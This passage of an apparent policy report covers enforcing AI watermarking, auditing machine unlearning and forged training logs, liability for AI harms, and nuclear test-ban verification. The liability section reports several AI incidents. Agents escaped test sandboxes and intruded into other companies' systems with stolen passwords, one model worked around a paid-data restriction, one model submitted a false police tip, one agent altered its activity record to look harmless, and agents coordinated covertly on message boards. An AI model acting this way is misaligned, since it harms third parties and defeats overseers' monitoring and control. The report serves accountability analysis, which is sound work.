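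According to the law firm Covington, draft guidelines from May 2026 defined feasible solutions as those a provider could implement with currently available technology. The standard should therefore rise as technology improves, unlike the American chip bill's first requirement, which appears tied to the date of enactment. The final guidelines are non-binding, according to TrustArc's *EC's Finalized Guideline Clarifies Transparency Obligations for Provider and Deployers* (2026), so the EU Court of Justice would make the final decision on what counts as feasible.

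A regulator would still struggle to prove that a weak watermark breaks the law. The Code requires marks to withstand screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, but it sets no maximum error rate. Until Europe has recognised benchmarks, providers test their systems against internal ones. A provider might show that its detector finds 90% of watermarks after compression, while the regulator argues that 97% was feasible. The regulator would then need evidence that another company had reached 97% on similar content at a reasonable cost, but the two companies may have run different tests. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, concludes that the technology for some of these duties is "not yet up to the task".

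California's law uses similar words, requiring hidden marks to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. A company could cite the impossibility proof to show that no watermark is permanent, but this would not excuse it for using one that disappears when a user crops the image. The state and the company would again have to argue about how durable, short of permanent, the watermark had to be.

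### Catching a provider that does not comply

Ordinary failures to mark content are much easier to prove. An official can open an account with a large provider, generate 300 images and run the provider's own detector on them. If the detector finds a mark in every image, the failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test runs. If it finds none, the official has strong evidence of a violation and knows which company is responsible. The test does not require access to a data centre or the model's weights. The official should use ordinary accounts so that the company cannot prepare special outputs for the test.

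The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the providers' part of the Code on 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral. xAI, Midjourney and Stability AI were not on the list, but Article 50(2) still applies to systems they offer in the EU, and officials can test those systems in the same way.

California's penalties may be too low to matter to the largest companies. The law sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a separate violation, so a single continuing failure would cost about $1.8 million a year. In the EU, a fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with annual sales of €10 billion.

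The basic duty to mark output is therefore enforceable against large providers now, although how robust the marks must be is still open to dispute. But marking doesn't give readers a reliable way to tell what is synthetic. A detected mark is useful evidence that AI helped make something, if forgery is unlikely. When a detector finds nothing, a careful website should report "no mark found" rather than something like "made by a human".

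## Data erasure duties and the verification of machine unlearning

People in the European Union can ask a company to delete information about them. Under Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the company has to comply if, for example, it had no legal basis for using the information. Deleting a record from a database is routine, but if the company has also trained an AI model on that record, the model may still hold some of the information. Removing it requires machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

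### Rules that reach trained models

The right to erasure matters for a model only if the model contains personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from it, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions. Authorities decide this case by case, and a company's claim alone is not enough.

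If a company trained a model unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The order must be proportionate, and the EDPB lets authorities consider whether a measure is technically and financially feasible.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. An early order required Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms derived even partly from illegally collected Facebook data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). In January 2021, the FTC gave the photo company Everalbum 90 days to delete models it had developed with illegally collected user data. CyberScoop later counted five such cases since 2019, including one against Amazon's Ring.

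The FTC may now be giving up deletion orders. On 30 March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that they "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The same day, the FTC settled with Match Group over the dating site OkCupid, which had given about three million users' photographs to the AI company Clarifai to train facial recognition. Match paid no fine, according to *Three Million Dating Photos Trained a Facial Recognition AI* (Ho, 2026).

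Copyright law can also apply to what a model has memorised. On 11 November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by the music rights society GEMA over nine German songs (RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*). ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics in response to simple requests, such as for a song's chorus. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, even though they were stored as probability values. It rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify specific data inside the model, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

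Hogan Lovells' case tracker listed an appeal in *GEMA v. OpenAI* as pending. American courts have not clearly taken the same view. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge considered memorisation only as a risk that the model would repeat the books and harm their sales, and did not analyse whether the weights were copies (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

### Why a model has no record to delete

An official can check whether a customer's record has been erased from a database by searching for the customer's name or number. Backups complicate the search, but each copy is stored somewhere the official can look.

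At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model's weights, and applies the average of those changes. A single example is therefore not stored in one place and can slightly alter millions of weights. The next step starts from the altered weights, so the example also influences what the model learns from all later data. Subtracting the example's original contribution would not undo this later influence.

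Asking the model questions doesn't show whether it has unlearned the data either. Suppose a woman asks a company to erase a web page with her address, and the model still gives the address afterwards. The company may have failed to remove the page's influence, or the model may have learned the address from a newspaper article. If the model no longer gives the address, it may have lost the information, or it may only have learned not to answer that question.

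### Four ways to comply

| Method | Cost of one deletion | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | About as much as the original training | The new model never used the data, if the company really left it out |
| Training in shards | With 20 equal shards, about a twentieth of full retraining | The same as full retraining |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually a small amount of extra training | Usually no proof that the data's influence is gone |
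| Output filter | A small cost for each answer | Only that the filter blocks the answers it recognises |

Full retraining gives the clearest result but is very expensive. The training run in the earlier example used 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, repeating it to erase one person's data would cost about $86 million. Retraining also doesn't affect copies of the old model that other people already have.

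Sharding reduces this cost, but the developer has to plan for it before training. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers. With 20 equal shards, a deletion that affects one shard requires retraining only one model, which in the example would take the same chips 4.5 days and cost about $4.3 million.

The saving shrinks quickly when many people ask for deletion. If 20 requests arrive together and each affects one random shard, the expected number of shards to retrain is

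20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8,

or about 64% of full retraining. With 100 requests, the company would have to retrain nearly everything. A person whose data appears in several shards also costs more to remove. And each model learns from only 5% of the data, which is a serious handicap for a large language model.

Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights, for example by training the model to stop giving certain answers. Some certified methods come with a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if their assumptions are met and the company followed the method. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) argues that test results alone are not enough for a certificate because the data can be so sensitive.

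A filter checks the model's answers before users see them but does not change the model's weights. It could block a woman's name, but it might miss an answer that describes her as the only dentist in her village. It might also block answers about other people with the same name. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter.

### Removed knowledge that comes back

Researchers usually test unlearning by teaching a model some facts, trying to remove them, and then asking the model about them. One common benchmark uses facts about invented authors, so the model cannot have learned them elsewhere. Another, MUSE, uses Harry Potter books and news articles, and tests whether the model can still reproduce their exact wording or answer questions about their general content.

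*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that a model can seem to have forgotten something in a standard test and still reveal it when the question changes. The paper tested unlearned models with rephrased questions, role-play and other prompts about the removed facts, and used another language model to judge whether the answers were readable and correct.

*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it chooses one. Private information that developers had tried to remove was still recoverable from these scores, without further training or access to the model's internal workings. A test of only the final answers would miss this information.

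*REBEL* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which paraphrased questions and questions in other languages brought back a large fraction of the suppressed facts. It also cites a case in which researchers extracted data after supposedly exact unlearning. Many failures of approximate methods probably occur because further training changes how a model retrieves knowledge without erasing it, as *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) suggests.

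The broadest comparison is *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), which tested eleven methods at three model sizes on two benchmarks. It checked whether each method removed the target data, preserved the model's other knowledge, avoided revealing whose data the developer had used, and gave an auditor evidence of the deletion. None of the existing methods it tested did all four.

The paper proposes extra training that makes the original and unlearned models differ clearly on the deleted data, in a way that auditors could see but ordinary users could not. The method performed well in the paper's tests, but the company creates the signal itself. An auditor would learn that the model now treats the deleted data differently, but this wouldn't prove that the data's influence is gone.

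Better tests would help regulators catch poor unlearning methods, but a clean result is weak evidence about how a model would answer questions the auditor didn't think of. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) warns against treating such measurements as deletion certificates or training models to score well on them.

### The same weights with or without the data

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that even a complete copy of the weights would not let an auditor prove that unlearning took place. In the simplest case, two people supplied identical records and one of them asks for erasure. The company could have trained exactly the same model using only the other person's record, so the weights cannot show whose record it used.

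The argument extends to records that are not identical, because training averages the changes from a whole batch. Two different batches can have almost the same average. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² measures how much the changes from single examples vary, the probability that a random batch's average is at least ε away from the overall average is at most

σ² / (b × ε²).

If this limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples, it falls to 1% for batches of 10,000. Two batches within ε of the overall average are within 2ε of each other, so one can replace the other with little error.

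A dishonest company could use this to forge its training log, replacing each batch that contained the woman's data with one that has nearly the same effect. The weights would stay the same, but the log would now describe a training run without her data. If unlearning only means having weights that could have come from training without the data, the company would have complied without changing its model. Thudi and colleagues tested such substitutions on a small model that recognises handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000, the substitutes reproduced the recorded weights with an error of about 10⁻⁶.

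Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, replied that an auditor could usually detect such forgeries. Repeating an honest training step also produces rounding errors. On the same kind of digit model, these were about 10⁻⁸ on the original type of chip and 10⁻⁷ on another. When a forger replaced every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than these rounding errors in two of the three number formats tested, and 100 times larger in the third.

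The reply is less reassuring for a typical erasure request, which may concern only one example in a batch. With one example in 100 replaced and a less precise number format, the errors in forged logs were sometimes no larger than those in genuine logs. But the forger has to replace the example every time it occurs in training, and the errors varied widely between steps, so at least one substitution might produce an error large enough to detect. The experiments covered only small models, with up to 5.7 million parameters. Auditors would also struggle to set an error limit, because one strict enough to catch forgeries on one chip could reject a genuine log from another.

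This debate concerns forged logs, so it doesn't fix the problems with audits based on the final weights. Suliman and colleagues' method works only if the auditor has the log and can repeat the steps.

### Auditing the process

An auditor therefore has to check how the company trained or changed the model, for example by using the replayable training transcripts proposed for treaties. Forgery would be harder if the company gave the auditor a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training, because it couldn't then choose convenient substitutes afterwards. Thudi and colleagues note that proof of which data a calculation used is not enough, since a company could run the calculation on substitutes. The auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

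Cryptography could allow such checks without exposing the data. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof system designed to resist two known ways of forging a log. As with a training treaty, however, neither such proofs nor secure hardware is ready for the largest models, according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025).

The audit also has to extend beyond the weights, because many AI products search documents, remember earlier conversations or pass information between agents. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that tests of the model cannot show that information has been removed from these other places, or that it will stay out after later updates. For example, a company could remove an address from the weights and reintroduce it the next day through a search index.

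### Deleting the model or blocking the answer

Regulators can avoid most of these problems by ordering a company to delete the whole model, because nobody then has to work out which weights contain whose data. An official can confirm that the product is gone and inspect the company's servers, although a hidden copy would be hard to find. In practice, the evidence may still be the company's own report. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, told the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted the models, and Mintz treats this report as confirmation.

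Deleting the model makes sense when unlawful data was central to it, as with a facial recognition system trained on photographs taken without consent. Destroying an $86 million language model over one web page would be hard to justify. Authorities that have to act proportionately will probably accept a lesser remedy.

Blocking the output is easier, and anyone can test it by repeating the questions that previously revealed the information. But it would not fully comply with the Munich court's order, which barred OpenAI from storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany as well as from reproducing them (Hogan Lovells). OpenAI could apparently comply with the storage part by keeping the models on servers abroad, without removing anything from the weights.

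The European Commission has proposed adding this compromise to the GDPR for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. A company that finds such data in a model would have to remove it, unless removal required "disproportionate effort". In that case, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties, according to the text reproduced by CED (2026). The Commission gives re-engineering the model as an example of disproportionate effort (Pinsent Masons). Since exact removal from a large model normally means retraining it, the exception could easily become the usual practice.

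The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026, and Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The governments' version would also expressly allow companies to train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Fewer people could then demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful.

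A better compromise would require the company to block the information immediately and leave it out of the next model it trains from scratch. An auditor could search the new dataset before training starts, which is much closer to checking an ordinary database. The company would also need a deadline for retiring the old model and any later versions built on its weights. This compromise would still fall short of Article 17, which requires erasure "without undue delay", because the old model could keep the data for months.

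## Liability and the attribution of harm

Most of the rules discussed so far try to prevent harm. Liability makes somebody pay after harm has happened, so no official has to inspect a data centre or test a model beforehand. Instead, the injured person has to bring a case, and usually has to prove that they suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, that the product was defective or the defendant was at fault (through carelessness, for example), and that the defect or fault caused the damage.

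AI can make it harder to establish that harm occurred, what caused it, and who is responsible. A company may not notice that an AI agent has entered its systems, and so may not know it has suffered damage. A model can respond differently to the same request because software picks its words partly at random, and there may be no record of the original exchange. One firm may train the model, another may build it into a product, and a customer may give it instructions and passwords. If the agent then acts on a stranger's computer, the victim has no contract with any of them and may see only an IP address.

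Attribution, meaning the work of tracing an event to its source, involves three separate questions:

- Which system acted?
- Which person or company is responsible for that system?
- Would the harm have happened anyway?

Logs and identifiers help mainly with the first question and sometimes lead to the responsible company. The last question often can't be answered from records at all.

### A false tip to the police

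On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a Philadelphia police web form for tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)).

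*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic learned of the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip, but could then find it in the website's records and confirm that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

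A lawsuit over this tip would probably fail because the tip did so little damage. If detectives had spent two weeks on it, or questioned an innocent man, the loss would have been real. But with no name on the form, the police would have had little reason to suspect an AI company, and the case would have depended on Anthropic coming forward.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, including some in which Claude worked around a restriction to get data that required a fee. Anthropic notified each government agency involved but did not name the affected organisations publicly, partly at their request.

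### Agents on other companies' systems

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its systems in July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company used an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what the intruder had done. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used.

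The agents were OpenAI's. They had been taking a hacking test in an environment without direct internet access, got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and went to Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day, as OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains, three matches connected the two investigations:

- OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion.
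- Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.
- It had also come across the same storage account.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July. It later reported that the models had used exposed passwords or keys for four accounts on other services, and said it would notify the services' owners.

That disclosure led Anthropic to search its own tests, where it found that Claude had intruded into other organisations' systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search started on 23 July and found three cases by the next day, the earliest from April. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had detected anything. Anthropic traced the cases from its test transcripts,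 without which the victims might never have learned what happened.

In one of the three cases, identifying which system acted is much easier than deciding who should pay. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry that it believed was simulated. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to scan them. Claude obtained passwords from this scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems, although it had not known the company existed when it published the package.

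Anthropic ran the model, Irregular supplied the test environment, and the security company's scanner apparently treated packages from the registry as safe to install. A court might divide the loss among the three companies. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but this describes how its engineers review mistakes and is not an admission of legal liability.

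Records can also provide evidence of fault. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using internal software to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI took the software offline on 5 July after an outage, made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within days, agents reached the internet through another flaw.

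A claimant's lawyer would argue that OpenAI had been warned. OpenAI could reply that nobody knew about the second flaw, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the importance of the messages between agents. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

It would be harder to establish which agent did what, because many agents used the same password for the internal software, and they posted stolen passwords on the message board for others to use. But Hugging Face would not need to tell them apart in court, since OpenAI ran them all. Similarly, someone hit by a company's van doesn't have to find out which employee should have checked the brakes.

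It is less obvious who is responsible when one organisation makes a model and another tests it. Anthropic made Mythos 5, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) chose the conditions for the British tests, which included disabling some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. If the software developer had accepted the model's malicious code and it had done damage, the victim could have had a case against either AISI or Anthropic.

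Outsiders sometimes find the agents before the developer does. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) describes a report from 4 September that a swarm of agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and turned it into a message board. OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its models.

### When the harm might have happened anyway

Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 patients suffer a certain injury in ordinary treatment, and that the figure rises to 3 in 1,000 when doctors use an AI tool. Among 10,000 patients treated with the tool, 30 suffer the injury, and about 20 of them would have suffered it anyway. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the probability that the tool caused a particular injury is

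(3 − 2) / 3 = 1/3.

American and English civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50%. On these statistics alone, all 30 patients would lose, and the manufacturer would pay nothing for the ten extra injuries. Patients could win only if the tool more than doubled the injury rate. If the rate rose to 5 in 1,000, the probability would be 60%, and all 50 injured patients could win, including about 20 whom the tool had not harmed.

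Even a complete log might not show whether an AI tool caused a patient's harm, because it would record what the tool recommended but not what the doctor would have done without it. The log would help much more if it showed that the tool had recommended ten times the normal dose for a particular patient.

The figure of one in three also assumes that the tool never prevents this injury. A tool that prevents one injury per 1,000 patients and causes two new ones would also raise the rate from 2 to 3. It would then have caused two-thirds of the injuries among its patients, enough to meet the standard. No one could tell from the overall rates which of these two tools was in use.

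A court could instead award each patient a share of the loss. If each injury costs €90,000, paying each of the 30 patients €30,000 would cost the manufacturer €900,000, the full cost of ten injuries. This gives the manufacturer the right incentive but undercompensates the patients the tool harmed. Courts accept this approach only in a few kinds of case.

Investigators can sometimes rerun an AI agent's behaviour, which they can't do with a patient. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports on tests that put models through replicas of Anthropic's incidents. The rate of severely harmful actions fell from 82% to about 31–33% with newer models. If the newer models caused harm only where the older ones would have too, using them would have prevented about 60% of the harmful outcomes:

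(82 − 32) / 82 ≈ 61%.

If a safer model avoids the harm when the incident is rerun, a claimant could argue that such a model would probably have prevented the harm, as long as one was available at the time. Reruns require the right model version, instructions and tools, and a realistic copy of the websites the agent used. A model that behaves well in a rerun may also have detected that it was a test.

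### Tools for tracing an agent

Five kinds of tool could supply some of the missing evidence. The ratings below use Ansari's readiness scale, but they are rough and are not Ansari's own.

| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log | What an agent did, and whether anyone changed the record | Deployable | Misses events that nobody recorded |
| Signed request | Which operator sent a message | Deployable | Many websites don't check signatures |
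| Agent identifier | Which agent acted, and for which customer | Near-term | No universal registry |
| Model version record | Which model ran, with which instructions and settings | Deployable | The company usually keeps it |
| Tracing to training data | Which documents influenced an output | Needs research | A similar text may not be the cause |

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it. If someone changes an old entry, the later fingerprints no longer match. The company has to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider regularly, or it could rewrite the whole log unnoticed. Web browsers rely on similar public logs to detect wrongly issued security certificates.

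Agents should not be able to edit the only record of their actions. When challenged, an agent in the British tests altered its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The institute discovered the incident because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic.

Even complete logs are of little use until someone reads them. Anthropic began its search of 481 million transcripts with a simple scan for signs of internet access, which flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. A large company can now run such searches, but an outsider would need access to the transcripts. Reuel and colleagues list access to user logs as an open problem, partly because the logs contain private information.

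Signed requests would let a website identify an agent's operator immediately, using the same kind of digital signature as signed image metadata. An internet standard for signing web requests has existed since 2024, and OpenAI adopted it for its ChatGPT agent in 2025. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had signed its requests and the Philadelphia site had checked them, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July.

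A signature from the operator does not show which customer gave the instructions. An agent identifier could include a code for the customer, much like a car's number plate. Only the operator could look up the customer from the code, and it would do so when a court ordered it. Both tools work best with operators who want to follow the rules. OpenAI's escaped agents sent some of their traffic through someone else's application, so Hugging Face would have seen that application's address and no OpenAI signature.

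Records of model versions matter because companies replace their models often. After the incident, OpenAI moved its research model to restricted storage instead of destroying it, so it can still be tested. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of which version ran, although cryptographic proofs could eventually confirm it. If a fake recording causes harm, a watermark may show which company's tool made the recording.

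Tracing an output to training data is the least mature of these methods, and Reuel and colleagues also list it as an open problem. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds word-for-word matches in a model's training data within seconds, but it needs access to that data. A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the text from that document. Other methods roughly estimate how an output would change if a document had been missing from training. Anthropic's researchers tried one in 2023 on models with up to 52 billion parameters. Most victims don't need these estimates. For example, someone who got dangerous medical advice from a chatbot has to show that the chatbot gave it, and the developer can resolve any dispute with its data suppliers later.

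### What the law presumes

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence by changing what the claimant has to prove. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software, including AI, counts as a product. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

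Claimants who present a plausible case can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This is a bigger change in much of Europe than it would be in the United States, where claimants can already demand a lot of material before trial. The Directive also tells courts to presume certain facts unless the company disproves them:

- The product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
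- The defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is typical of it.
- Either or both are presumed if the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that they are likely.

The last presumption could help someone injured by a model whose workings nobody understands. It would help the patients in the earlier example less, because a one-in-three chance is hard to describe as likely. They might do better by proving that the tool was defective and that their injury is typical of the defect. The manufacturer would then have to disprove the causal link, probably with the same statistics, and national courts would have to decide whether a two-thirds chance of another cause is enough to do so.

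A company may also have deleted its logs by the time a claimant sues. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require providers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a claimant under the Directive has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company's identity. A court can hardly penalise a company for failing to disclose logs it has lawfully deleted. Lawmakers could fix this without new technology by requiring companies to keep logs for longer, though they would then store more private data.

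The Directive would probably not have helped the victims of the 2026 incidents, even if it had applied in July. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data, but not companies for business losses. OpenAI had also never put its research model on the market. Hugging Face would more likely have to rely on ordinary negligence law and prove that OpenAI was careless.

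In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier. Businesses could have used it too. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These cases therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

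Strict liability would go further by making a company pay for certain harms no matter how careful it had been. Many legal systems already treat keepers of dangerous animals this way. Under such a rule, Hugging Face would still have to show that the agents were OpenAI's and caused the loss, but not that OpenAI should have stopped its tests on 27 June.

Strict liability for AI tests could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since they might have to pay damages for each one they found. Anthropic voluntarily searched millions of transcripts and notified victims who had not noticed the incidents. Lawmakers who want strict liability should therefore also require companies to keep logs, search them and notify victims, and let courts presume against a company whose logs are missing.

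Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute the causal link, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else. Utah has had a similar rule for consumer-protection cases since 2024. Neither law decides how a developer, a tester and a customer should share the cost of the harm.

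### Harm with nobody to sue

When the victim knows whom to sue, liability depends less on technical attribution than people often claim. Nobody has to explain why the model acted as it did, and in Europe a court can presume some of what the claimant can't prove. Better logs would mainly make these trials cheaper and their outcomes more accurate. But a presumption can't identify the company or person who ran an unknown agent.

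In mid-July, Hugging Face thought the intruder might be using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. It learned who the operator was within days because OpenAI kept records, investigated and got in touch. A criminal running an open-weight model on private machines would have done none of this. Recognising the model would not have been enough to identify the criminal, because thousands of people could have had the same weights.

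The victim could try suing the company that published the weights. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that publishes a model as part of its business may still fall under the directive. That company would argue that the criminal had changed the model or removed its safeguards. Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but this doesn't help the victim much if nobody can find that person. Ansari notes that controls on the platforms a model uses can remain after further training has removed the controls built into the model. A website could refuse agents without a valid signature, but an agent might still pose as a person using an ordinary browser.

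Courts have occasionally made defendants pay without proof of which one caused the harm. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a harmful drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, with each to pay according to its market share. This worked because they had all sold essentially the same drug. AI models differ in what they can do and how well their developers protect them, so the same rule would make careful companies pay for harm that careless companies and criminals cause.

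A compensation fund seems fairer for people injured by untraceable AI agents. European countries already have funds for victims of hit-and-run drivers, and the Directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when no liable company can pay. A levy on AI companies could finance it. The fund could pay victims without anyone identifying who ran the agent, but it would not deter operators who expect to remain anonymous.

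## Whether rules should wait for technology

Several of the rules described so far require companies or regulators to do things they cannot yet do. Legislators can postpone such a rule, as the European Union did with part of its AI Act in July 2026. They can leave out the part that nobody can enforce, as the nuclear test ban of 1963 did with the tests that were hardest to verify. Or they can set a deadline and expect industry to catch up, as the American Clean Air Act of 1970 did with limits on car exhausts that no carmaker could meet at the time.

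### The test ban of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. That summer, experts from both sides met in Geneva to work out which tests they could detect. They concluded that about 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

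But seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared spying and later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

In the early 1960s the United States usually demanded 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If the Soviet Union had hidden ten tests among them and inspectors had picked tremors at random, 20 inspections would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one test, seven a 53% chance, and three a 27% chance. Inspectors could have improved these odds by starting with the most suspicious tremors. But neither government could determine from seismology what chance of detection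 was high enough.

President Kennedy wrote in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the United States had already cut its demand from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that inspections were generally unnecessary and that he was offering two or three only to reach an agreement. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

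Technical doubts also gave opponents an argument. After the Geneva meeting, new American data suggested, wrongly as it later turned out, that the experts had badly underestimated how hard it was to distinguish tests from earthquakes. Secretary of State Christian Herter was willing to accept an imperfect system because the risk of discovery would discourage cheating, but conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. Better seismographs could not have answered a further objection from the heads of the American armed forces, who wanted to keep testing to stay ahead in nuclear weapons.

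The treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). Western governments had worried that a ban without rigorous checks would set a bad precedent for later agreements (ADST, 2016), and they avoided this by banning only what they could monitor from outside.

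Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant public health success because it ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, although France and China continued. It did much less to slow the arms race. Underground testing increased after 1963, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

### Better seismology and the later treaties

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban underground tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They now had to measure the size of an explosion as well as detect it. In the 1980s, American officials said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the officials had misread the signals. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock beneath Nevada, so an explosion there looked larger from a distance than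 one of the same size in Nevada.

A small correction makes a big difference here. Seismic magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 when the force of an explosion increases tenfold. If the Soviet rock added 0.3 to the magnitude and an analyst ignored this, the estimate would be too high by a factor of

10^(0.3 / 0.75) ≈ 2.5.

A lawful test of 100 kilotons would then look like an unlawful one of 250.

In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The scientists placed a cable in the ground near the bomb and calculated the bomb's force from how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, 16 years after they had signed it. The measurements helped, but each side let the other's scientists in only because relations had improved enough.

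The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Its monitoring system, planned to have 321 stations, records vibrations in the ground and oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. In October 2006 the unfinished system detected North Korea's first test, which had a force of less than one kiloton. The Geneva experts had hoped to detect most underground tests of five kilotons.

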